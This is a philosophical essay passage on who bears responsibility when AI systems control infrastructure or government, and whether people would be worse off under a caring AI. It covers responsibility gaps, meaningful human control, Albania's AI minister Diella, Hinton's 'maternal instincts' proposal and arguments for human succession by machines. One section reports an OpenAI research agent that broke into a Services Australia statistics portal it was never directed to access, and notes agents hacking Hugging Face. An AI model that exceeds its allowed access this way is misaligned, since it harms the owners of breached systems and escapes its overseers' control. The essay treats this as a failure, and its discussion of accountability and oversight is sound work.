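Competition is a better excuse. If neighbouring towns have cheaper power because they have dismissed their operators, a council that keeps its twelve may lose its factory. This pressure is weaker than a threat at gunpoint, but it does reduce each council's blame. It also gives every council a reason to ask for a common rule, such as a national law requiring all grids to keep a restart crew. If the national government could pass that law and didn't, it takes on much of the blame. No such authority exists between countries, so we can conclude at most that governments should have tried to reach an agreement. A government that tried hard and failed would deserve little blame for joining a race it could not stop.

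### The responsibility gap

Suppose the council did everything a careful buyer could, the AI's developer tested it thoroughly, and the error came from something the AI had learned on its own in year fourteen. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody could fairly be blamed in such a case. He thought people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The maker of a lift can do both, because it decides in advance what the lift will do. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. He thought we must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody would be responsible for some harms.

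One reply is that people can be to blame for using something unpredictable. Someone who keeps a tiger in the garden cannot know whom it will bite or when, but knows that it might bite someone. This reply is convincing when the danger is well known and the benefit small, but less so when the machine is safer than what it replaced, as the town's AI was for twenty years. Legislators can still make the developer or the owner pay regardless of fault, which would compensate the families of the thirty dead without establishing who was to blame.

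Deborah Johnson objected in 2015 that such gaps are not inevitable, because people decide whether to build machines that nobody answers for and whether to accept them. Sven Nyholm argued that machines seldom act alone. He said they work towards goals that people set, under the supervision of people who can stop or change them, so those people are responsible, much as a commander is responsible when subordinates carry out a plan. Both replies hold as long as someone can supervise the machines. In year twenty nobody could, and the developer may have gone bankrupt years before.

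Danaher suggested in 2022 that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. If there is not enough power for both the care home and the maternity ward, whoever decides between them will do something terrible and may feel guilty for life. Letting a machine decide would be humane because it would spare them that choice. But people might also use the machine to avoid looking for a third option or asking why there was so little power.

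### Control without a hand on the switch

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". They were writing partly about autonomous weapons, and they thought that having a person in position to press the button was neither necessary nor enough for such control.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Suppose the town's AI cut power to the hospital before the factory because the factory's contract carried a larger penalty. It would have followed its programming exactly but still failed this condition, because one of the council's reasons for having a grid was to keep patients alive.

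The tracing condition adapts the idea behind the drunk driver case to the design of machines. It requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one of the people who designed or operate it understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly blame them for its effects. A buyer who doesn't understand the machine fails the condition, and so does an engineer who understands it but thinks she isn't responsible for how it is used.

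A superhuman AI might satisfy tracking better than any earlier machine but make tracing impossible. It could weigh the needs of every household more carefully than the council ever did, yet nobody would be able to follow its reasoning. This would not be meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, even if everyone was pleased with the results. That may matter even to someone who cares only about results, because if nobody understood the system, people would have no way to know that it was still responding to their reasons.

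### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. It had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and that these would become 100% free of corruption, but the government gave no details of how people would oversee the system. He later told the New York Times that Albania is a country of cousins, whereas technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffee, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

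MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that his officials promised less and did not intend to leave procurement to Diella alone. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. This is a journalist's accusation, not a court's finding, but it illustrates a real danger. If citizens believe that an incorruptible machine awards the contracts, they may stop watching the people who run it.

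In the Constitutional Court, 39 opposition members of parliament challenged the presidential decrees of September 2025, which had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. They argued that the president had no power to create such a post. The court rejected their request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently. They said that responsibility for anything officials do through AI always stays with the body or official that holds the legal power, and that neither can use the technology as an excuse. The court also required human oversight and a way to suspend such a system if someone tampered with its data.

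In Hart's terms, the court left role responsibility and liability responsibility with people. The court also noted, in a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), that Diella lacks a ministry's financial independence. A bidder who unfairly lost a contract therefore could not collect damages from Diella.

The ruling did not decide the merits of the case. The court held that the members of parliament had no standing to bring part of it and that the decrees were not the kind of act it could review. Two of the judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, thought the court should have examined the merits. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they argued that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter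 of image.

Rama had by then adopted similar language. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility, and that behind every public decision there must be "a name that can be called to answer", as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports in Albanian. That is a sound rule, but a government could satisfy it by naming someone who has no real control over the decision. If Diella ranked ten thousand bids a year and Rama signed the list, he would be legally answerable for all of them while knowing almost nothing about any of them. The rule would help citizens only if fear of liability made him insist on enough staff to check the rankings.

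### An apology in Sydney

OpenAI's appearance before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October 2026 is a clearer example of people answering for a machine's actions. In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards had been asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

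Nobody had told the agent to break in, which on Matthias's account might look like a responsibility gap, but OpenAI did not claim one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, opened with an apology and said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". He treated the lack of an instruction as part of the failure, not as a defence. This seems right, since OpenAI had chosen to run an agent without the usual safeguards where it could reach other people's computers.

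Kwon apologised for the company's own conduct as well. OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. The agency had therefore failed to some extent in its own role, though it did nothing to cause the break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon called OpenAI's response "not good enough" and said the company would now notify those affected immediately, add monitoring during training and support laws that make reporting compulsory.

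An apology is a weak form of liability. It is a much lighter penalty than a fine, and the head of the company, Sam Altman, declined to attend. For nearly two months, nobody answered for the breach because nobody knew about it. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI discovered it while reviewing past training after its agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Information Age reports that the review covered billions of runs. If AI acts on that scale, people can take responsibility for what it does only if someone monitors it, and most of that monitoring will have to be automatic.

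The hearing worked because OpenAI still had control. It could search its records, change its training and promise to do better. At a similar inquiry, Mara could apologise for the council's past decisions, but she could not keep a promise to run the grid better until she had found some operators.

### What the Vatican asks for

*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI published in January 2025 by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education with Pope Francis's approval, states that only humans are truly moral agents. It concludes that people who use AI to make decisions must bear ultimate responsibility for them, and that someone must be accountable at every stage. That July, a message from Pope Leo XIV to a United Nations summit on AI, signed by Cardinal Pietro Parolin, placed responsibility first with those who develop, manage and oversee AI systems, but added that users share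 it.

The claim about moral agents depends on a religious view of what a person is, and someone who thinks that a machine could understand reasons will not accept it. The claim about accountability doesn't need that view, and the Albanian judges reached much the same conclusion from a constitution. But both arguments depend on there being human decision-makers. If there are none left, it is no use insisting that they are responsible, so the Vatican's position is most useful as advice to people who still have decisions to hand over.

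### Jonas and Anders

Most of those who would suffer from a bad handover may not be born yet. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that traditional ethics had neglected such people because earlier generations could do little to harm them. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979), he proposed a new basic duty, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the continuation of genuine human life.

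Jonas modeled responsibility on a parent's duty to a newborn child. The child can offer nothing in return and has made no agreement with anyone, but it needs care and the parent can give it. For Jonas, this was enough to create a duty. Critics reply that a need doesn't by itself show that anyone ought to meet it, but few people would say a parent needs a further reason to care for a newborn. If power over a helpless being brings responsibility for it, then people who can decide whether later generations control their own lives have a very large responsibility.

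The word "genuine" matters because Jonas held that people's first duty is to make sure there will still be beings who can take responsibility. A population that machines kept alive and healthy would fall short of this if it could no longer take responsibility for anything important. On his view, then, the councillors owed the town's children electricity and also the ability to look after the grid, or at least a real choice about whether to do so.

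Anders doubted that people could feel responsibilities of this size, because of what he called the Promethean gap between what they can make and what they can imagine. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* explains that the larger a technology's effects are, the less its users feel answerable for them. A person can mourn one death and perhaps ten, but can think of a hundred thousand deaths only as a number. Anders described computing machines that "assume responsibility" while people stand by and gratefully give it up.

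Anders's example was General Douglas MacArthur in the Korean War. Accounts of the episode differ, so it is safer as an illustration than as history. In Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, MacArthur himself used a computer to calculate whether the United States should intervene, while Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* says the decisions were taken from him and given to an "electronic brain". Anders was interested in how the machine could take in only what people could express in figures, so that the destruction of lives and countries became an entry under profit or loss. Whoever acted on the result could feel that they had merely read it off the machine.

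Anders was describing how people feel, not excusing them. Around 1960 he exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, a pilot who had flown in support of the bombing of Hiroshima and could not bear his guilt. Others called Eatherly ill, but Anders thought his guilt was a sane response to having played a small part in something monstrous. Perhaps Anders was too hard on the pilots who felt no guilt, since they may have believed that the bomb shortened the war. But his point is useful to anyone deciding on a handover. If they try to picture a failure and can't, their calm is not evidence that the handover is safe.

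### The duty to hand over

The strongest argument for handing control to AI starts from the same concern for people's lives. Suppose the human operators of a country's power grid make mistakes that kill ten people a year, and an AI would reduce that to two. A minister who keeps the operators because she values human control lets eight more people die each year. Their families could fairly say that her job was to protect them. If AI could also protect people better against epidemics, famine and war, it would save many more lives, and those in charge would have a duty to hand over control. Jonas cannot easily dismiss this argument, because he himself considered whether a well-informed and well-meaning tyranny might protect future generations better than a democracy, since voters are reluctant to make sacrifices.

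He advised giving more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones when the stakes are high. That doesn't settle whether AI or people should be in charge, since there are bad forecasts for both. An AI might go wrong with nobody able to stop it, and people left in charge might fail to stop a plague.

One objection is that the minister can't verify the premise that the AI protects people better. Over twenty years the AI would save 160 lives. If handing over completely also created a risk of a failure that killed 100,000 people, the expected deaths would cancel the benefit once that risk reached 160/100,000, or 0.16%, over the same period. To be 95% confident that the risk was lower than this, testers would have to watch about 1,875 grids for twenty years each without such a failure. No country can do that, so the minister would have to rely on an understanding of how the AI works. If nobody understands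 it well enough, the claim that it protects people better has been verified only for ordinary years. The families of the eight would answer that the minister hasn't verified her operators against rare disasters either. This is fair, but people know more about how human operators fail, and the operators can be replaced.

The objection from irreversibility concerns how the minister hands over the grid. She could let the AI run it 95% of the time and have a human crew run it the rest of the time to keep up its skills. Ignoring wages, this would save 152 lives over twenty years, eight (5%) fewer than using the AI all the time. If the crew could reliably step in and prevent the disaster, she would need to be sure that the risk of disaster was below 8/100,000, or one in 12,500, before dismissing it. So the argument for using the AI is much stronger than the argument for making its use permanent.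 Keeping a crew almost completely answers the objection for a power grid, but less so for a superhuman AI that ran a whole economy, because a crew that could take over from it might have to be very large, and the crew's interference could do harm.

Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that having power over others doesn't always disempower them. He borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their agreement and for their benefit. He also notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is very different from a democracy's. People might therefore choose an AI administration as a team chooses a coach, and those living under a murderous ruler might be wise to do so. But players can leave the team. If people could never withdraw their consent to an AI administration, that consent would show only what they wanted when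 they gave it.

People who agree to a small role for an AI have not agreed to a larger one. Diella has the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha, who had agreed that the government could use them for its online assistant. She is suing because, she says, nobody asked her whether they could also be used for a minister. Ta Nea reports that she gets unwanted attention in the street and that people now call her Diella. A citizen who accepts an AI's advice on tax forms, then on benefits, then on budgets, may likewise find that it governs her, although nobody asked her whether it should.

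Children cannot consent to what was decided before they were born. A supporter of the handover would point out that this is true of every constitution. It troubled Thomas Jefferson so much that in 1789 he proposed letting all laws lapse after 19 years, which he reckoned was roughly a generation. Few countries have gone that far, but most let later generations amend what they inherit, which an irreversible handover would not allow.

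These objections do not completely defeat the argument for handing over control. If people had excellent evidence that an AI was safe, could not get its benefits any other way, and faced a disaster that would otherwise kill most of them, they probably ought to hand over control, even permanently. But they would still be responsible for that decision, even if it was justified, as parents are when they put a sick child in a surgeon's care.

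### What passes to machines and what stays with people

If superhuman AI arrives, human responsibility for survival and well-being could end in some of Hart's senses of responsibility, because machines would control both, and grow in others, because people could prevent disasters that they cannot prevent today. How far each change goes depends on whether people can still overrule the machines.

Causal responsibility would pass to machines more easily than other kinds. If machines grow the food and make the medicine, they keep people alive in the same sense that rain does. People would still be among the causes, through what they built and failed to stop, but their share would become harder to see over time.

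Role responsibility doesn't pass on so easily, because a role belongs to whoever law or custom gives it to. A government that could use AI to prevent a famine would have more duties than governments have now, because it could no longer invoke "ought implies can" and plead that the famine was beyond its power. A government that had lost control of the AI systems would have a reduced role, but it would still have to warn people, limit further handovers and look for ways to regain control. The role would carry no duties only if the government could do none of these things.

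People remain responsible for the handover itself, especially those who had the most power and the best information, such as the heads of AI companies and the governments that could have restrained them. A clerk who used AI because her employer told her to deserves very little blame, and people born afterwards deserve none because they never had the choice. Once everyone who made that choice had died, no living person would be to blame for a later disaster, and better record-keeping could not change that.

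Machines might one day be responsible in the capacity sense, as people are. If an AI really could understand reasons and act on them, it might come to have duties of its own and deserve blame for neglecting them. That would not automatically release people from their own responsibility, because one party can gain responsibility without another losing any. When a babysitter neglects a child, parents who knew she was careless are also to blame. People would keep their general capacity even if AI outclassed them, but they might lose the particular understanding they would need to judge how well the AI was looking after them. A generation that saw this coming would be responsible for whether the next one had that understanding.

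## Would people be worse off if AI looked after them?

People might lose something even if they handed control to an AI that understood what they needed, wanted them to have it, and kept everyone safe, healthy and comfortable for centuries. The loss would be harder to identify because nobody would be hungry, ill or afraid.

### Work and the rest of life

Danaher welcomed human obsolescence in work but feared it in the rest of life. He argued that work, by which he meant activity done for pay, is bad for most people most of the time, and that societies should speed up its automation. He thought the conditions of employment were bad and getting worse, so even people who enjoy their jobs may be in a bad arrangement.

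Outside work, he saw five threats. Machines could leave people with nothing to achieve, make the world so hard to understand that people become superstitious about it, take up their attention, and manipulate or dominate them. Machines could also turn people into "moral patients", who receive well-being but do nothing to bring it about. Talking to Mason, he illustrated this last threat with the film *WALL-E*, in which humans float around a spaceship in electric chairs, eating fast food and watching screens while robots do everything else.

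A kind AI would remove some of these threats. It would have no reason to manipulate people for profit, and it could patiently explain how things work, at least to those able to follow. But as it got better at solving problems, people would have less left to achieve.

In 2021 Danaher and Sven Nyholm called this loss an "achievement gap". It is the reverse of a responsibility gap, because something good happens and nobody deserves the praise. They judged achievements by how valuable the result is, how far the person rather than luck brought it about, how much she put into it, and whether she acted freely. A doctor who used to work out difficult diagnoses may now read a machine's diagnosis to the patient. She acts as freely as before, but her own part is less valuable, takes less effort, and does less to bring about the cure.

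*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, shares their general concern about automation but argues that their claim about achievement gaps rests on several ambiguities. The claim could mean that some achievements will disappear, which is almost bound to be true, or that there will be fewer achievements overall, which doesn't follow. Photography took work from portrait painters but gave photographers something new to be good at. Superhuman AI, however, would be better than people at the new activities too.

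### Merging and playing

Danaher considered two ways for people to avoid ending up like the passengers in *WALL-E*. One was to become cyborgs, for example by having computer chips implanted in their brains. But he worried that workers who already have to compete over education would also have to compete over implants, and that perhaps only an elite could afford the good ones. Another problem is that if the implant kept improving and the brain didn't, the implant would eventually do nearly all the thinking, which would create an achievement gap within the person.

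He had more sympathy for people who use technology to experience something new rather than to keep up with machines. Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist, has an antenna in his skull that turns colours into sound. Harbisson would have no reason to remove it just because a machine could detect colours better.

Danaher preferred the other remedy, a "virtual utopia" in which people devote much of their lives to games. They could play in computer simulations but wouldn't have to, because he considers a game virtual if its players know the rules are arbitrary. He used the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition, in which a game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, rules that forbid the most efficient way of reaching it, and players who accept those rules. In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole. The most efficient way would be to carry it there, but the rules forbid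 that, so a robot that could do it perfectly would be no use to a golfer.

Many people think a life of games would be trivial. Danaher replied that players can master difficult skills and treat each other well, and that they would still have friends, families and neighbours. By the standard he set with Nyholm, games preserve most of what makes something an achievement, since a player can bring about the result herself, work hard for it and do so freely. But games usually lack a valuable result. That matters little to someone who loves chess, but it matters to a scientist who has spent her life looking for a cure for her brother's disease. If AI found the cure first, she would be delighted, but she would have nothing so important left to do, and a game about curing diseases would be a poor substitute.

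Her loss is real but much smaller than the loss of her brother would have been. Ending disease would be well worth it even if medical researchers had to replace their work with hobbies.

### When no effort is needed

Danaher mainly had in mind a world in which people don't have to earn a living. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort isn't needed for any practical purpose. The reviewer Daniel S. Smith explains the difference with the example of Bill Gates, who doesn't have to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental world, technology would keep his teeth clean without his noticing, and a pill would keep him fitter than exercise could.

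Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Bostrom calls most earlier utopias "shallow" because people in them still have problems and just handle them better. Removing the problems would change leisure as well as work. People who garden, learn languages or decorate their houses usually want the vegetables, the conversation or the nice room, and a machine could supply any of these faster. Even a parent reading a bedtime story might wonder whether the child would be better off with a machine that reads more skillfully.

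Bostrom offers what The Independent describes as "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure. The second is the quality of experience, which people might deepen by enhancing their minds until they could fully appreciate a landscape or quantum physics. The third is activity that people enjoy for its own sake. The fourth is artificial purpose, meaning a goal nobody needs to reach, such as the top of Mount Everest. The fifth is "sociocultural entanglement", meaning things people have reason to do because of their ties to others, such as caring for someone they love or making a gift by hand.

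Pleasure and fine experiences are good, but the passengers in *WALL-E* could have them without leaving their chairs. The third and fourth defences are close to Danaher's games. The fifth is different because it gives people something useful to do. If a man wants a scarf knitted by his granddaughter, or forgiveness from his sister, no machine can provide it, however capable it is.

This defence depends on the grandfather still wanting the scarf. In what Bostrom calls a "plastic" utopia, people could change their own minds and bodies as they liked, so he could remove his wish for the scarf and she could remove her boredom. They would then have to decide which wishes to keep. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) objects that Bostrom relies too heavily on the values of people like himself, and points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. Someone who lived for millions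 of years might stop needing a purpose. This is a fair criticism of claims about all future people, but it would not console the first generation, who would enter utopia with their current values.

### People who don't have to work

Many adults already live without paid work, so there is some evidence about how it affects them. The most famous study is of Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its textile mill at the start of the Great Depression. About three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in work. For a book published in 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel collected diaries, visited homes and recorded how people walked down the main street.

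The villagers had far more free time and did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging. Most men stopped at least twice on their way down the street, while few women did. The women still had households to run, and their days stayed more structured. The researchers judged that most families had become resigned.

But the villagers were also very poor. When the researchers sorted families by mood, those they called unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult. The resigned had 30, the despairing 25 and the apathetic 19, so we can't tell from the study how much of the despair came from having nothing to do and how much from having little to eat. The villagers hadn't chosen to stop working either, and they lived in a society that still expected men to have jobs.

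Retired people usually have an income and are rarely looked down on for not working, but the effects of retirement on their health vary. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) used American death records to compare men just below and just above 62, the age at which Americans can first claim a state pension and about a third do. Deaths among men rose by about 2 per cent just after they turned 62. Hans Bloemen, Stefan Hochguertel and Jochem Zweerink (2017) studied Dutch civil servants who were unexpectedly offered a brief chance to retire early. Among the men, early retirement reduced the probability of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. Both designs account well for the tendency of sick people to retire sooner, so the effect may depend on what people retire from and what they do next.

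A German study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although their daily routine hardly changed. Unemployment had apparently hurt them because they were failing to do what others expected of them. This is encouraging for Danaher, since people would not be expected to work in a world where nobody did. Still, retired people have decades of work to look back on, and many of them look after grandchildren or run local clubs. Someone born into a world without necessary work would have no career to look back on, and might not be needed to help with grandchildren or clubs.

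In a basic-income trial in 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people of working age €560 a month whether or not they found a job. They worked about six more days a year than a comparison group, and rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8. But fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey, and happier recipients may have been more willing to reply.

In a larger American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the second and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement didn't last.

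These trials show that a modest regular payment doesn't make most people idle or miserable. They can't show much more, because the payments were temporary, most recipients still needed wages, and everyone around them was living in an ordinary economy. Even a trial that freed people from having to work couldn't test how they would fare in a society where nobody needed them to do anything.

### An artificial mother

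Geoffrey Hinton thinks people should accept depending on AI and try to make it care about them. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that companies would fail to keep AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any controls. He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead. As Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton said the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

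Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct into AI. An AI that could rewrite its own code might also delete that instinct. Hinton responded to this second problem at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said that a mother whose baby is crying may want to sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a good reason to expect an AI that cared about people to go on caring, but it doesn't show how to make an AI care in the first place.

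*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proposes, as a start, that a neural network should first learn to care, as a child does, and then put this care before its own reward, however large the reward becomes. Care needs this priority because if an AI merely gave it a weight of 1,000 points, a reward of 1,001 would be enough to make the AI harm someone.

Even if Hinton's proposal worked, a baby has only limited control over its mother. Its crying can bring her to the cot, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and who looks after it. Babies also grow up, and a good mother helps them learn to manage without her. In Hinton's version, people would never catch up with the AI. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he stated on one of his slides that the AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

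The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, told CNN that he was framing the issue wrongly. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and she said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. But Hinton's proposal is for machines that people could no longer use as tools. If he is right that such machines are coming, Li's alternative would require people not to build them.

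### A kind master

Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the arrangement precisely because people couldn't fire the AI.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that freedom is the absence of domination rather than the absence of interference. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, whether or not he ever does, so a slave with a kind master is still not free. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit used the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but he still dominates her because law and custom allow him to stop her whenever he chooses.

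Hinton could reply that Torvald might change his mind, while a properly built AI would not. That would make people safer, but on Pettit's account it would not make them free, because they would still have no control over the AI's power. Pettit accepted interference that the person affected controls. If you ask a friend to keep the key to your drinks cupboard and return it only at a day's notice, he doesn't dominate you by refusing to hand it over tonight, since you set the terms and can end them. People could likewise live freely under a powerful AI if they could direct it and dismiss it.

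Whether a machine can dominate anyone may depend on whether it has a will that people must please. A dam has no such will, so the people who live below it are in danger but are not dominated. Depending on an AI like that would be a risk rather than a form of unfreedom. But an AI that formed plans for people and could decide to refuse their requests would be much more like Torvald.

Thomas Simpson raised a broader objection in 2017. A large enough group of citizens could always band together and strip someone of their rights, so if the mere power to interfere destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free. Simpson may have shown that perfect freedom from domination is impossible, but people can still be more or less free from it. Citizens would have to organise, and some might refuse to join in, whereas an AI that ran everything would need nobody's help.

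If the AI never used its power against anyone, people's days might pass exactly as they would if they were free. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter would conclude that people had lost nothing. Pettit's readers have to decide whether they would take Nora's place if they were certain Torvald would stay kind.

### Passengers on a cruise ship

The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries less about the AI in control than about what happens to the people in its care. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that civilisation has survived only because each generation has taught the next, and he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on this teaching. If machines could run everything, there would be little practical reason to keep doing it. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) quotes Russell's description of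 people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

Russell calls this loss of human skill enfeeblement. It differs from domination, which can happen even to highly skilled people, because people could forget everything they know and still be formally in charge. Enfeeblement could also result from sensible choices. A student might not learn surgery because machines operate better, but if every student does the same, nobody will be able to tell whether the machines are operating well.

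A kind AI might notice that people were losing their skills and sometimes refuse to help, as a parent might make a child tie her own shoes. But adults could fairly complain about being denied help they wanted, in a way the child couldn't. The AI would have to either overrule them for their own good, which Pettit would object to, or let them forget their skills. Russell wants a cultural remedy, in which people value autonomy and ability enough to keep learning without being made to. Chess players already do this, but it may be harder to motivate people to learn practical skills like sewage treatment.

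Rousse agrees with Russell about the danger but fears that people would lose the capacity to care about anything, which he considers more important than knowledge. By caring he means a set of skills that need practice: noticing that something matters, putting it into words, committing oneself without a guarantee of success, and making and keeping promises with other people. Someone who has AI write all her difficult letters, as some users of Claude did with their romantic messages, gets less practice at working out what she wants to say. Rousse therefore suggests designers ask whether a system helps people exercise these skills or does the work for them.

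He offers no measurements showing that the capacity to care is declining. The people of Marienthal stopped borrowing books when they had all day to read them, which may support him, but hunger and worry could also explain it. Caring also doesn't always require difficulty, since people love their friends even when the friendship is easy.

### Successors

Some thinkers consider it too narrow to ask only whether people would be worse off, because the machines might matter too. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit its culture instead of its genes. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

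Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argues that succession is inevitable. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons: nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He said people could choose to see these beings as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

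People can hold this view without disliking humanity. Parents are usually glad when their children surpass them. If knowledge, kindness and happiness are good in themselves, it may look like prejudice to want less of them so that humans can be the ones who have them. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argued that people who could create a much better future population with little sacrifice would have a strong reason to do it. Nobody would have to be killed, since people could have fewer children while artificial beings took their place.

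Sutton's argument, if it succeeds, shows what will happen but not that it will be good. Its last step is also uncertain, since the cleverest people rarely run countries, although the intelligence gap between people and superhuman AI would be much wider than any gap between people. Intelligence is also a poor measure of who deserves the future. Hinton said in Tenerife that people deny chickens rights because they consider themselves more intelligent, and he questioned whether intelligence should decide who deserves more.

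A more serious problem is that the successors might not be conscious. A civilisation of machines that felt nothing could fill the galaxy with science and music that nobody enjoyed. Bostrom has compared this to a Disneyland with no children. There is no accepted test for consciousness in machines, so people could choose unconscious successors without ever finding out.

Even if the machines were conscious and happy, comparing them to children would not justify pushing aside people who are alive and want to stay. Parents don't normally have to give up their homes and their say in politics when a child is born. Moravec himself imagined people enjoying a long retirement supported by machines. If there is room for both, the machines' happiness is no reason for people to disappear.

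Shiller's gradual version avoids this objection but assumes that it would do little harm to living people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how people would feel if they could live out their normal lives but knew that no more humans would be born. He thought that many of them would lose interest in much of what they do, because they rely on others to carry it on. Machines could carry on some of it. A physicist might not mind if a machine completed her theory, but a man teaching his daughter their family's language wants her to speak it to her own children.
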